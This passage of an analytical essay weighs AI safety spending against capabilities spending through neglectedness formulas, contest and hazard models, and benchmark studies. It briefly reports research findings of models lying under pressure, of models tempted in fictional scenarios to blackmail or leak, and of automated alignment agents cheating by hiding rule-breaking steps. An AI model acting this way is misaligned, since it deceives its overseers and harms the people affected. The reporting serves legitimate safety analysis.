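An evaluator could leave indirect effort out of neglectedness and lower tractability to compensate, or weight indirect effort by its usefulness and include it in both factors. 80,000 Hours expects roughly the same result either way.

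Suppose that direct spending on AI safety is $300 million a year and that indirect effort achieves as much as another $700 million would. Suppose also that a 1% increase in total effort, or $10 million, would solve 0.1% of the problem. An evaluator who counts only direct effort would consider a 1% increase in direct spending. This increase would cost $3 million and raise total effort by 0.3%, so it would solve 0.03% of the problem.

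| What the evaluator does | Cost of 1% more effort | Share of the problem solved | Solved per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all effort in both factors | $10 million | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Counts direct effort and lowers tractability | $3 million | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Counts direct effort but does not lower tractability | $3 million | 0.1% | 0.033% |
| Counts all effort and also lowers tractability | $10 million | 0.03% | 0.003% |

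The two consistent methods give the same value for an extra dollar. Forgetting to lower tractability overstates that value by a factor of 3.3, and adjusting twice understates it by the same factor. Both consistent methods require an estimate of the $700 million, and 80,000 Hours concedes that indirect effort is hard to measure.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

One way to look for indirect effort is to check whether more capable models do better on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) did this for dozens of models and tests. It used each model's results on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A statistical method called principal component analysis combined these results into one capabilities score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. The paper then calculated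 the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety score. This correlation is 100% if the two scores rank the models in the same order and −100% if they rank them in reverse order.

| Safety test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
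| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

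Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a test such as TruthfulQA hardly differed from them.

Ren and colleagues concluded that many of the tests mainly measure capability, which lets companies present a stronger model as a safer one, a practice they call safetywashing. An optimist could instead read the results as evidence that capabilities work takes care of half of AI safety. Ren and colleagues did accept that if a test measures a real safety property and scores on it also rise with capability, larger models will probably fix the problem and safety researchers should work on something else.

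Later studies have separated what a model knows from how it behaves. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 cases in which models were given a reason to state something false, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms. The first answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the second. Across 27 models, factual accuracy rose with training compute (a correlation of 87.3%), but honesty under pressure fell (−59.9%).

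Results are similar for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, models judge whether a record of an agent's actions is safe. Their scores had a 71% correlation with general knowledge when they got credit for recognising both safe and unsafe records, but 16% when they got credit only for recognising safe ones. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −44% across 21 models).

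*PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found little connection between general capability and a model's tendency to take unsafe actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and the most prone to unsafe actions, while the highly rated Claude 4 Sonnet was much less prone. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. Capabilities work therefore seems to supply knowledge that safety needs, but it doesn't reliably make models behave well. Most of this evidence comes from models much weaker than today's.

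### What customers pay for

Companies have a commercial reason to fix some safety problems, since few customers want a model that invents legal cases or deletes their files. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems could hold back capabilities, because nobody can make good use of a system they cannot control. A company would then have to pay for alignment research to get full value from its other spending.

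Hallucination, in which a model makes things up, is the clearest case of a problem that matters to both customers and safety researchers. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes an interpretability method for reducing it. The method reads signals inside a model that indicate how likely a statement is to be true, then uses them as rewards in further training. Hallucinations fell by 58%, at about a hundredth of the cost of having a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the answers. A company could adopt the method purely to sell a better product. But estimating indirect effort would require knowing how much companies spend on reliability because customers ask for it, which the experiment doesn't show.

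Customer demand has not made all models safe. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested how 14 models responded to harmful requests, scoring 1 for a refusal and 0 for full compliance. Average scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both perfect scores came entirely from filters that blocked every request before it reached the model. These filters provide protection but don't change how the model itself would respond.

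Customers may also want behaviour that safety researchers are trying to prevent. In the short run, a model that will lie is more useful to someone who asks for a misleading press statement. A model that deceived its developers during testing could still be an excellent product, so customers would have no reason to complain.

### AI models as safety researchers

Capabilities spending also produces tools that safety researchers can use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Researchers measured how much each training method closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. The earlier Institute for Progress figures, 23% for two people and 97% for Anthropic's models, are shares of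 this gap rather than percentage improvements. The two people worked for seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more, at a cost of about $18,000.

The best method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, tasks that the AI researchers had not worked on. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system.

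In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours designing training methods for a small model. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the experimenters rejected methods that significantly reduced general capability. For each failure, the top-ranked method improved results on a hidden test.

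For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150.

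These tasks suit AI because a benchmark can score the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that on problems without such a score, automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. Training would tend to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Even with benchmarks, Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by hiding a step that broke the rules.

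Faster capabilities work also gives safety researchers less time to use each model as a tool. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to work with each generation. Researchers with enough chips could compensate by running twice as many agents, but doubling the number of people who check the results would be harder.

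The same models also speed up capabilities research. In the simple race described earlier, doubling the productivity of both sides does not make safety more likely to finish in time. Safety research may even speed up less because, according to Anthropic, alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves problems whose solutions are hard to verify.

### Safety methods that make models more capable

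Some safety spending indirectly advances capabilities. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies adopted it because it made their products better. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, treats this as an example to follow. It argues that, without widespread international regulation, safety methods should be so good that every developer wants them.

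*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) is a more recent example, which addresses the safety problem of training models on tasks that people cannot judge well. A model generates its own labels for a set of examples, with the labels chosen to be consistent with one another, and is then trained on them. On three tests, of mathematics, truthfulness and answer quality, this method matched training on correct labels and beat training on labels from crowd workers. Where models were already far better than people, it brought out their abilities better than human labels did. An assistant trained this way scored higher on chat and safety than one trained on commercial-grade human labels, but lower on mathematics and coding.

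Other safety methods make models less capable. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment raised one Qwen model's TruthfulQA score from 56 to 61 but lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 82 to 66. A Llama model gained seven points on TruthfulQA and lost only two in mathematics. Whether safety work speeds up capabilities therefore depends on the method and the model, so a single rate for the whole field would be a guess.

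### Moving 1% or 10% to the safety side

The table shows how three of the earlier ratios change if part of capabilities spending counts as safety effort. The 1% and 10% shares are illustrations, not estimates.

| Safety and capabilities spending | None counts as safety | 1% counts | 10% counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million and $300 billion, the popular comparison | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 90 | 1 to 9 |
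| $140 million in grants and $12 billion of research compute | 1 to 86 | 1 to 46 | 1 to 8 |
| $860 million, including the laboratories' own safety work, and $11.3 billion | 1 to 13 | 1 to 11 | 1 to 5 |

If S is safety spending, C is capabilities spending and s is the share of C that counts as safety, the new ratio is

(S + sC) / (C − sC)

When S is much smaller than sC, the ratio is close to s/(1 − s), which is 1 to 99 for a share of 1% and 1 to 9 for a share of 10%. In the popular comparison, 10% of capabilities spending is $30 billion, a hundred times the direct safety budget. The ratio then depends almost entirely on the guess about s, and doubling direct safety spending would hardly change it.

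These figures treat a dollar of indirect effort as equal to a dollar of deliberate safety work. If indirect work were discounted by 80%, as in the academic estimate, $30 billion of relevant work would count as $6 billion, and the popular ratio would be 1:47. Reclassifying safety spending as capabilities work changes the ratio less. If a fifth of the $300 million were reclassified, roughly the rate that the AI Futures Project assumes for safety compute, the ratio would go from 1:1,000 to 1:1,250.

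A single percentage also doesn't show which safety problems receive the indirect effort. Suppose capabilities spending includes $30 billion of work that reduces hallucinations and none that stops models from deceiving their developers. The ratio for AI safety as a whole would be 1 to 9, but research on deception would have no more money than before.

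## How capabilities spending changes the value of one more safety dollar

If capabilities spending grows tenfold, one more safety dollar can become worth more, become worth less or keep the same value, depending on how safety and capabilities spending together determine the risk. If s is yearly safety spending and c is yearly capabilities spending, the value of one more safety dollar is the rate at which the benefit rises with s while c stays the same. Capabilities spending therefore affects this value only if c appears in the formula for that rate.

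Four formulas for the benefit of safety spending cover most of what people seem to have in mind. Two use logarithms, one models safety and capabilities spending as competing in a contest, and one adds up the chances of catastrophe over time.

### Logarithms of spending and of the ratio

The simplest formula ignores capabilities spending. If the benefit of safety spending s is log s, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a research field, the next dollar adds 1/s. A donor can still treat capabilities growth as making the whole problem more important, as long as they count that growth only once.

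Someone who thinks that risk depends on the ratio of safety spending (s) to capabilities spending (c) might write the benefit as log(s/c). In this model, capabilities spending affects the level of risk but not the value of the next safety dollar, which adds about 1/s whatever the value of c.

This seems wrong at first, because $1 million hardly moves the ratio when capabilities spending is enormous. It makes more sense if we think of a required ratio that nobody knows. In the earlier race, safety researchers finished in time if s/c exceeded N/M, the work needed to make AI safe divided by the work needed to build it. Suppose that N/M lies somewhere between one in a million and one, and that it is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. Cotton-Barratt's formula for problems of unknown difficulty then applies, with s/c in place of total spending:

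chance of safety = log(1,000,000 × s/c) / log(1,000,000)

With $300 million spent on safety and $300 billion on capabilities, the ratio is 1:1,000 and the chance that AI is safe is 50%. Another $1 million for safety raises that chance by 0.024 percentage points. If capabilities spending grows to $3 trillion, the chance falls to 33%, but another $1 million still raises it by 0.024 points. The extra $1 million now raises the ratio by only a tenth as much. However, the ratio required for safety is as likely to lie between 1:10,000 and 1:1,000 as between 1:1,000 and 1:100, and the second range is ten times as wide. An increase of a given size is therefore ten times as likely to reach the required ratio when it starts from the lower ratio, so the two effects cancel.

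They cancel only while the ratio is within the plausible range. Cotton-Barratt describes two kinds of problem for which returns are not logarithmic. Some include a predictable amount of unavoidable work. If testing each new model properly cost at least $1 for every $500 of capabilities spending, a small donation to safety at a ratio of 1 to 1,000 would achieve nothing. Other problems have a slow method that is sure to work, which limits how difficult they can be. Having people check everything an AI system does might be such a method, and much of the probability would then be concentrated at one high ratio.

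Few people would spread their beliefs about the required ratio of safety to capabilities spending evenly, either. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating a problem's difficulty as unknown if no tenfold range has more than about a 30% chance of containing it. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale can be just wide enough to pass this test. If the present ratio is at the centre of that curve, a tenfold rise in capabilities spending lowers the value of the next safety dollar by about a quarter. If the present ratio is ten times higher than the centre, meaning safety is probably well funded, the same rise increases the value by about a third. These changes are small for a tenfold rise, so the less anyone knows about the required ratio, the less capabilities spending matters to a safety donor.

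### Safety and capabilities as rivals in a contest

Economists use contest functions to study lawsuits, elections, wars and patent races, in which each side's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with its rival's. The version named after the economist Gordon Tullock, which *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) calls arguably the most popular, gives each side a chance equal to its share of the total effort. If safety wins with probability s/(s + c), the next safety dollar adds

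c/(s + c)²

With s = 1, the value of the next safety dollar falls from 0.0098 at c = 100 to 0.0010 at c = 1,000, about a tenfold drop. When c is much larger than s, the value is close to 1/c, so the size of the safety field hardly matters. At c = 1,000, doubling s from 1 to 2 lowers the value by only 0.2%.

The formula can also be derived by adding luck to the earlier race. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, surveys several derivations, including one that starts from a patent race in which each firm may make its breakthrough at any moment, with a probability that depends on its spending. If safety researchers spend a third as much as capabilities researchers, and each dollar buys the same chance of finishing, safety finishes first a quarter of the time.

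The model of AI companies in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) leads to the same formula. In it, companies divide their computing power between safety (s) and performance (c). The odds of avoiding disaster rise with safety computing power and can fall as the system becomes more capable. If both effects are proportional to computing power, the odds are s to c, and the chance of a safe outcome is s/(s + c).

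The plain version of the contest model treats a safety dollar and a capabilities dollar as equally powerful. With $300 million spent on safety and $300 billion on capabilities, it gives a 0.1% chance of a safe outcome, which is far more pessimistic than most people who work on AI risk. Contest models can also give one side an advantage. If a safety dollar counts *a* times as much as a capabilities dollar, the chance becomes *a* × *s* / (*a* × *s* + *c*), where *s* is safety spending and *c* is capabilities spending. Someone who puts the chance of safety at 90% today, with a spending ratio of 1 to 1,000, has to set *a* at 9,000. A tenfold rise in capabilities spending then lowers the chance to 47% and makes the next safety dollar 2.8 times as valuable. In the plain version, the same rise cuts the value of that dollar about tenfold, because the model assumes that safety is already almost certain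 to lose.

The result also depends on how strongly effort affects the outcome. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer 1989) raises each side's effort to a power m. If m is 1 or less, returns diminish from the start. If m is 3, each safety dollar achieves more than the last until safety spending reaches 79% of capabilities spending. In that case, a tiny safety field would be a poor investment because of its size.

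### Danger that adds up over time

A contest is decided once, but AI systems could cause a catastrophe at any time over many years. Gan models this using hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time if none has happened yet. The total hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole dangerous period, and the chance of surviving that period is e^(−H). A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.4.

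Suppose the total hazard is H = kc/s, where c is capabilities spending, s is safety spending and k is a constant. Doubling capabilities spending then doubles the hazard, and doubling safety spending halves it. In Gan's formula, safety research instead builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). The two formulas agree about the effect of safety spending if S = log s, because e^(−log s) = 1/s. Growth models in economics also use power laws for hazard, with various exponents.

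The chance of survival is e^(−kc/s), and the next safety dollar raises it by

(kc/s²) × e^(−kc/s), or H × e^(−H)/s

With s = 1 and k = 0.001, this is about 0.09 at c = 100, 0.37 at c = 1,000 and 0.0005 at c = 10,000. As capabilities spending rises, an extra safety dollar first becomes more valuable and then becomes nearly worthless.

The value of one more safety dollar peaks when the total hazard, H, is 1, where the chance of survival is 37%. Increasing safety spending by 10% removes a bit less than a tenth of the hazard, so it removes more when the hazard is larger. But removing some of the hazard only helps if people survive the rest. When H is 0.1, the 10% increase raises the chance of survival from 90.5% to 91.3%. When H is 1, it raises it from 36.8% to 40.3%. When H is 10, it removes ten times as much hazard as when H is 1, yet survival rises only from 0.005% to 0.011%. *A formalization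 of negelectness and it’s implications*, a short EA Forum post, similarly argues that reducing existential risk in general is worth more when the risk is already low, because there is more likely to be a future to protect.

Under the formula, doubling capabilities spending multiplies the value of the next safety dollar by twice the current chance of avoiding catastrophe. That value nearly doubles if the current risk of catastrophe is 1%, rises by half if the risk is 25%, and falls by half if it is 75%.

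Safety spending can also have rising returns in this model. At c = 10,000, doubling s from 1 to 2 makes the next safety dollar about 37 times as valuable. Returns start to diminish once the total hazard falls below 2, which is when the chance of survival rises above about 14%.

### The four formulas together

This table uses s = 1 and k = 0.001. Its numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows, because a gain in a logarithm and a gain in probability are different quantities.

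| Formula | Benefit | Value of the next safety dollar | c = 100 | c = 1,000 | c = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending alone | log s | 1/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | log(s/c) | 1/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contest | s/(s + c) | c/(s + c)² | 0.0098 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Total hazard | e^(−kc/s) | (kc/s²) × e^(−kc/s) | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.0005 |

At c = 100, the chance of catastrophe is 99% under the contest formula and 10% under the total hazard formula. Because of this difference in starting risk, the two formulas' results for a rise in c to 1,000 can seem to conflict. The next table adjusts a and k to give both formulas the same starting risk, and shows how a tenfold rise in capabilities spending changes the value of the next safety dollar.

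| Present chance of catastrophe | Logarithm of the ratio | Contest | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no change | 8.4 times as much | 9.1 times as much |
| 10% | no change | 2.8 times as much | 3.9 times as much |
| 50% | no change | a third as much | a fiftieth as much |
| 90% | no change | an eighth as much | almost nothing |

For the same starting risk, the contest and the hazard formula give the same direction of change. A donor who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect capabilities growth to make safety dollars more valuable, and a donor who thinks it is likely should expect the opposite. AI researchers in the survey Jones cites gave median risks of 5% or 10%. At those risks, a tenfold rise in capabilities spending makes the next safety dollar roughly three to six times as valuable. The ratio of capabilities to safety spending rises tenfold, so it would overstate the change.

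### Evidence for each formula

Ignoring capabilities spending makes the most sense if safety results last. Researchers could test whether they do by checking if methods developed on older models still work on newer ones with little extra effort. Feng expects diminishing returns where benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets. A test for deception that works on every later model would fit that description fairly well, but a method that researchers have to rebuild for each generation would not, and the work needed would grow with capabilities spending.

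The logarithm of the ratio suits people who believe that there is a required ratio of safety to capabilities spending but have almost no idea what it is. Researchers could ask experts what range they think the required ratio falls in. If the experts gave no tenfold range much more than a 30% probability, the formula would be a fair approximation. If they agreed that $1 of safety spending for every $50 of capabilities spending was enough, capabilities spending would matter a great deal to a donor whenever the actual ratio was close to that figure.

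A contest model fits best if the outcome depends on which side finishes first. Estimating one requires knowing how safety and performance each respond to more computing power. Jensen and colleagues assume that both follow a power law, but note that far less research exists on how safety scales. In their model, θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep the system safe as performance improves. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, doubling both budgets leaves the odds of avoiding disaster unchanged when θ is 1. When θ is 2, doubling them cuts the odds by about 30%, so the ratio of the two budgets no longer determines the risk.

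The total hazard is the natural choice if catastrophe could come from many separate failures. Records of serious incidents could help test whether they rise in proportion to capabilities spending and fall in proportion to safety spending, though small incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophic ones. The assumption that hazard doubles when capabilities spending doubles is also open to doubt. Some of the hazard in Gan's model depends on how long people live with AI at each level of capability, and faster progress shortens that time. If more spending mainly brings the same systems sooner, total hazard may rise by a much smaller proportion than spending.

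A richer company can spend more on both capabilities and safety, so watching what happens as companies get richer won't show how capabilities spending alone changes the value of one more safety dollar. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make disaster more or less likely once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below a certain size.

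### Safety without safety spending

Hirshleifer pointed out that when a contest depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, a side that makes no effort loses everything. Applied to AI, this would make catastrophe certain if nobody spent money on safety. The hazard formula has the same problem. But engineers who want a working product do some useful safety work even without that money, and Gan assumes that half of the initial rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power.

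Suppose a fraction q of capabilities spending is as useful for safety as direct safety spending. The benefit becomes log((s + qc)/c), and the next safety dollar adds 1/(s + qc). If safety spending (s) is $300 million, capabilities spending (c) is $300 billion and q is 1%, this spillover is equivalent to $3 billion of safety spending. The next safety dollar then adds an eleventh of what it would without spillover. If capabilities spending grew tenfold, the value of the next safety dollar would fall by another factor of about nine.

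Spillover therefore matters more to a donor than the size of the ratio. Capabilities spending drops out of the logarithmic formula if there is no spillover, but with even 1% spillover, nearly all the effective safety work comes from the capabilities budget. A donor who counts only direct safety spending will then greatly overestimate the value of a gift. For a problem that receives no spillover, the next dollar is still worth 1/s.

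### Which earlier arguments hold up

The argument that earlier workers use up the best opportunities holds in both logarithmic formulas. It is even stronger in the hazard formula when the risk is low, because doubling safety spending then cuts the value of the next dollar to about a quarter. It fails in the plain contest, where safety spending is so much smaller than capabilities spending that returns barely diminish.

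Safety researchers are working against a deadline, which is a good reason to judge how much danger we are in by the ratio of safety to capabilities spending. But a worse ratio makes a donation to safety research more valuable only under a further assumption, such as that the total hazard is still low.

Competition for researchers and chips makes the world less safe, but it doesn't change the value of a donation in the logarithmic formulas. If capabilities spending doubles salaries, the existing safety budget pays for half as many people, and so does a new $1 million gift. The gift therefore still increases the safety workforce by the same percentage. The competition does matter to a company that is dividing up its own chips.

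Companies may still choose too little safety because they don't bear the costs that fall on other people, but this is a separate matter from how much the next dollar achieves.

### Adding safety or removing capabilities

The argument about doubling the small side survives best, and it can be made exact. In the formula log(s/c), adding a dollar to safety is worth 1/s and removing a dollar from capabilities is worth 1/c. Removing a capabilities dollar is therefore worth s/c of adding a safety dollar. At $300 million against $300 billion, campaigners would have to remove $1,000 of capabilities spending to match one extra dollar for safety. (The earlier figure of 500 was for doubling the ratio all at once.)

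The same exchange rate holds for the contest and for the total hazard. In both, multiplying the two budgets by the same number leaves the risk unchanged, so a 1% rise in s exactly offsets a 1% rise in c. A donor can therefore use the ratio to work out how much safety spending would offset a given rise in capabilities spending, even where the ratio doesn't determine how much good either kind of dollar does.

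The answer then depends heavily on how one measures the ratio. Suppose a campaigner persuades an investor not to put $100 million into a frontier laboratory, and nobody else replaces the money. At a ratio of 1 to 1,000, this is worth as much as $100,000 for safety research. At 1 to 13, the ratio that includes the laboratories' own safety work and counts only research computing, it is worth about $7.7 million. The 1 to 13 ratio is the better guide if the investor's money would have paid for research.

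Laws and treaties usually cut capabilities spending by a percentage, so the size of the capabilities budget doesn't affect how funding them compares with funding safety research. Suppose a $10 million campaign seeks a law that would halve capabilities spending for a year. If safety already receives $300 million a year, giving the $10 million to safety research instead would raise log(s/c) by 0.033. The campaign has the same expected effect if its chance of success is 4.7%, whether companies spend $300 billion or $3 trillion. If safety already receives $860 million, the campaign needs only a 1.7% chance. Absolute neglectedness matters here because the alternative use of the money is safety research, whose value depends on how much is already spent on it.

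Pessimists have a further reason to prefer large, unlikely changes. When the total hazard is 10, raising safety spending by 10% adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the chance of survival. A 1% chance of cutting capabilities spending to a tenth adds about 0.37 points, roughly 55 times as much. A 1% chance of a tenfold increase in safety spending would add as much and involve far less money, but the field may not be able to absorb the extra money quickly.

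In some contests, each side's chances of winning depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both versions from basic assumptions. In the difference version, adding the same amount to both sides leaves the chances unchanged, and Hirshleifer showed that an extra unit of effort has an equally large effect whichever side makes it. Removing a capabilities dollar would then be worth as much as adding a safety dollar. This is hard to believe when effort is measured in dollars, because giving each side another $300 million would double the safety field and add only 0.1% to capabilities spending, and few people would expect the risk to stay the same.

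Risk more plausibly depends on the difference between levels of progress than on the difference between amounts of spending. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the hazard depends on how far the most capable AI system is above a safety threshold, which rises as alignment research advances. If both levels grow with the logarithm of spending, the gap between them is log c − log s plus a constant, where c is capabilities spending and s is safety spending. The gap then depends only on the ratio of c to s, and the exchange rate is again s/c safety dollars per capabilities dollar.

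Two other effects could change the exchange rate. Slower progress gives safety researchers longer to work with each generation of models. If halving capabilities spending also made every safety dollar 20% more productive, removing a capabilities dollar would be worth about a quarter more than s/c. Companies might also respond to better safety research by speeding up. If a 1% rise in safety spending led them to raise capabilities spending by 0.5%, half the benefit would disappear. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, likewise suggests that technical safety research may not be enough unless people also consider how it is deployed and governed.

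The exchange rate treats safety research and slowing down as substitutes, but each can make the other more useful. *Against racing to AGI* points out that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, and argues that large parts of the field lose value if developers cannot stop or change course. A test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if the developer releases the model anyway. A donor who already funds such tests may therefore do more good by helping build the ability to pause than the ratio of s to c implies.

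## What models say about safety research under a deadline

The formulas in the last section cover a single period, with one figure for safety spending and one for capabilities spending. When capabilities advance from month to month, there are three ways to measure safety effort: the total to date (which economists call a stock), the amount per month (a flow), and safety's share of all resources.

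Suppose three laboratories each start with 100,000 chips and use 5,000 of them for safety research. Their chips double every six months, so each has 800,000 after a year and a half. One laboratory keeps using 5% of its chips for safety research, another keeps using 5,000 chips for it, and the third uses 5% for a year and then stops safety research.

| Laboratory's policy | Safety chips in month 18 | Safety share in month 18 | Total to date, in chip-months |
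|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 40,000 | 5% | 303,000 |
| Constant amount | 5,000 | 0.6% | 90,000 |
| Constant share for a year, then nothing | 0 | 0% | 130,000 |

The laboratory that stopped appears worst by both monthly effort and share, but it has done more safety work in total than the laboratory that kept 5,000 chips running.

Cotton-Barratt's quick rule used annual spending in place of the total to date. This does little harm in a field that has grown steadily for a long time. If spending has always doubled every six months, for example, the total always equals about 8.7 months of spending at the current rate. The substitution is less safe when growth changes suddenly, or when a deadline makes the order of the work important. To choose between the three measures, we need a model of how safety work reduces danger over time.

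### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Gan models one laboratory during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The laboratory divides its compute, K, which doubles every six months, among capabilities research (share x), safety research (share s) and customers.

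Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where φ(F) is the productivity of research. It rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up the work on their successors. If the laboratory halves x, progress slows by 29% at any given capability and amount of compute. But the finish moves only from month 18 to month 22, because the slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

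Safety knowledge, S, is a stock that grows at the rate

dS/dt = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/5%)) per month

Gan measures knowledge by how much it reduces the hazard. Adding 0.69 units of knowledge (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard at every later stage, and a laboratory with a 5% safety share takes eight months to learn that much. Half of the learning at that share needs no dedicated compute and could come, for instance, from studying models that customers already use.

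The hazard is

(h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in use, and k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one, per unit of capability gained. Slower progress adds months of exposure to h but doesn't change the total danger from k. It also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most capable models arrive.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

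In Gan's reference case, the laboratory puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan says these scenario inputs are not estimates. Gan assumed the compute shares and took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

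The safety learning rate of 0.086 has a similar origin. The same example supposed that a system of risk limits could lower the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and chose the learning rate that would produce it. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

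Gan also runs the model with starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. These change the level of risk but not the comparison between taking safety compute from customers and taking it from capabilities research. The model is therefore better suited to showing what follows from an assumption than to predicting the chance of catastrophe.

### Five per cent of a growing total

Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no compute and the other half rises with the square root of the share. If the extra chips are diverted from customers, the equations imply that the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 65%. Using every chip for safety, 20 times the reference share of 5%, would make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

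The total number of chips doesn't affect learning in this baseline. A laboratory learns as much per month from 5% of 800,000 chips as from 5% of 100,000. This would be reasonable if safety researchers had to run their experiments on the newest models and each experiment needed more chips as the models grew. Under this assumption, one more safety chip adds an eighth as much learning in month 18 as at the start.

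Because s is a share of all compute, including the chips that serve customers, this favours relative neglectedness less than it seems to. A laboratory that moves chips from serving customers to capabilities research lowers its ratio of safety to capabilities. It still learns just as much about safety each month, but it has less time to learn because dangerous models arrive sooner.

In one variant, Gan makes the compute-driven half of learning depend on the amount of safety compute instead of its share. The laboratory still has a 5% safety share and reaches every stage on the same date, but the chance of catastrophe at full speed is now 59.2%. Compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so a constant share gives safety researchers eight times as many chips. The speed of compute-driven learning rises with the square root of compute, so this half becomes 2.8 times as fast by the end, and learning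 as a whole becomes 1.9 times as fast.

Over the full period, the laboratory gains 38% more safety knowledge than in the baseline. Most of the extra knowledge arrives late, but it still helps because, at full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. The total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.90, which implies a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−0.90), or about 59%.

Gan switched from share to amount without changing how dangerous the models were. Gan could equally have made them more dangerous, until this variant also gave 75%. The lower figure shows how much the result depends on an untested assumption about learning, and is no reason to think the real risk is lower.

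In the amount variant, total compute does not affect what a safety chip achieves, as absolute neglectedness implies. Each additional chip adds less learning as the safety effort grows, but the decline is slower than under logarithmic returns. Once there are eight times as many safety chips as at the start, one more chip adds about a third as much learning as it would have at the start, compared with an eighth as much under logarithmic returns.

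### Spillover and other variants

The table compares allocating 5% of compute to safety with allocating 14.5%, under different assumptions about safety research. Capabilities research keeps 50% of compute in both cases, so the extra compute for safety comes from the share used to serve customers.

| Assumption about safety research | Chance of catastrophe, 5% share | Chance of catastrophe, 14.5% share |
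|---|---|---|
| Baseline: learning depends on the share | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Learning depends on the amount of compute | 59.2% | 35.2% |
| Safety work also advances capabilities | 75.0% | 58.7% |
| Both of these changes | 59.2% | 36.2% |
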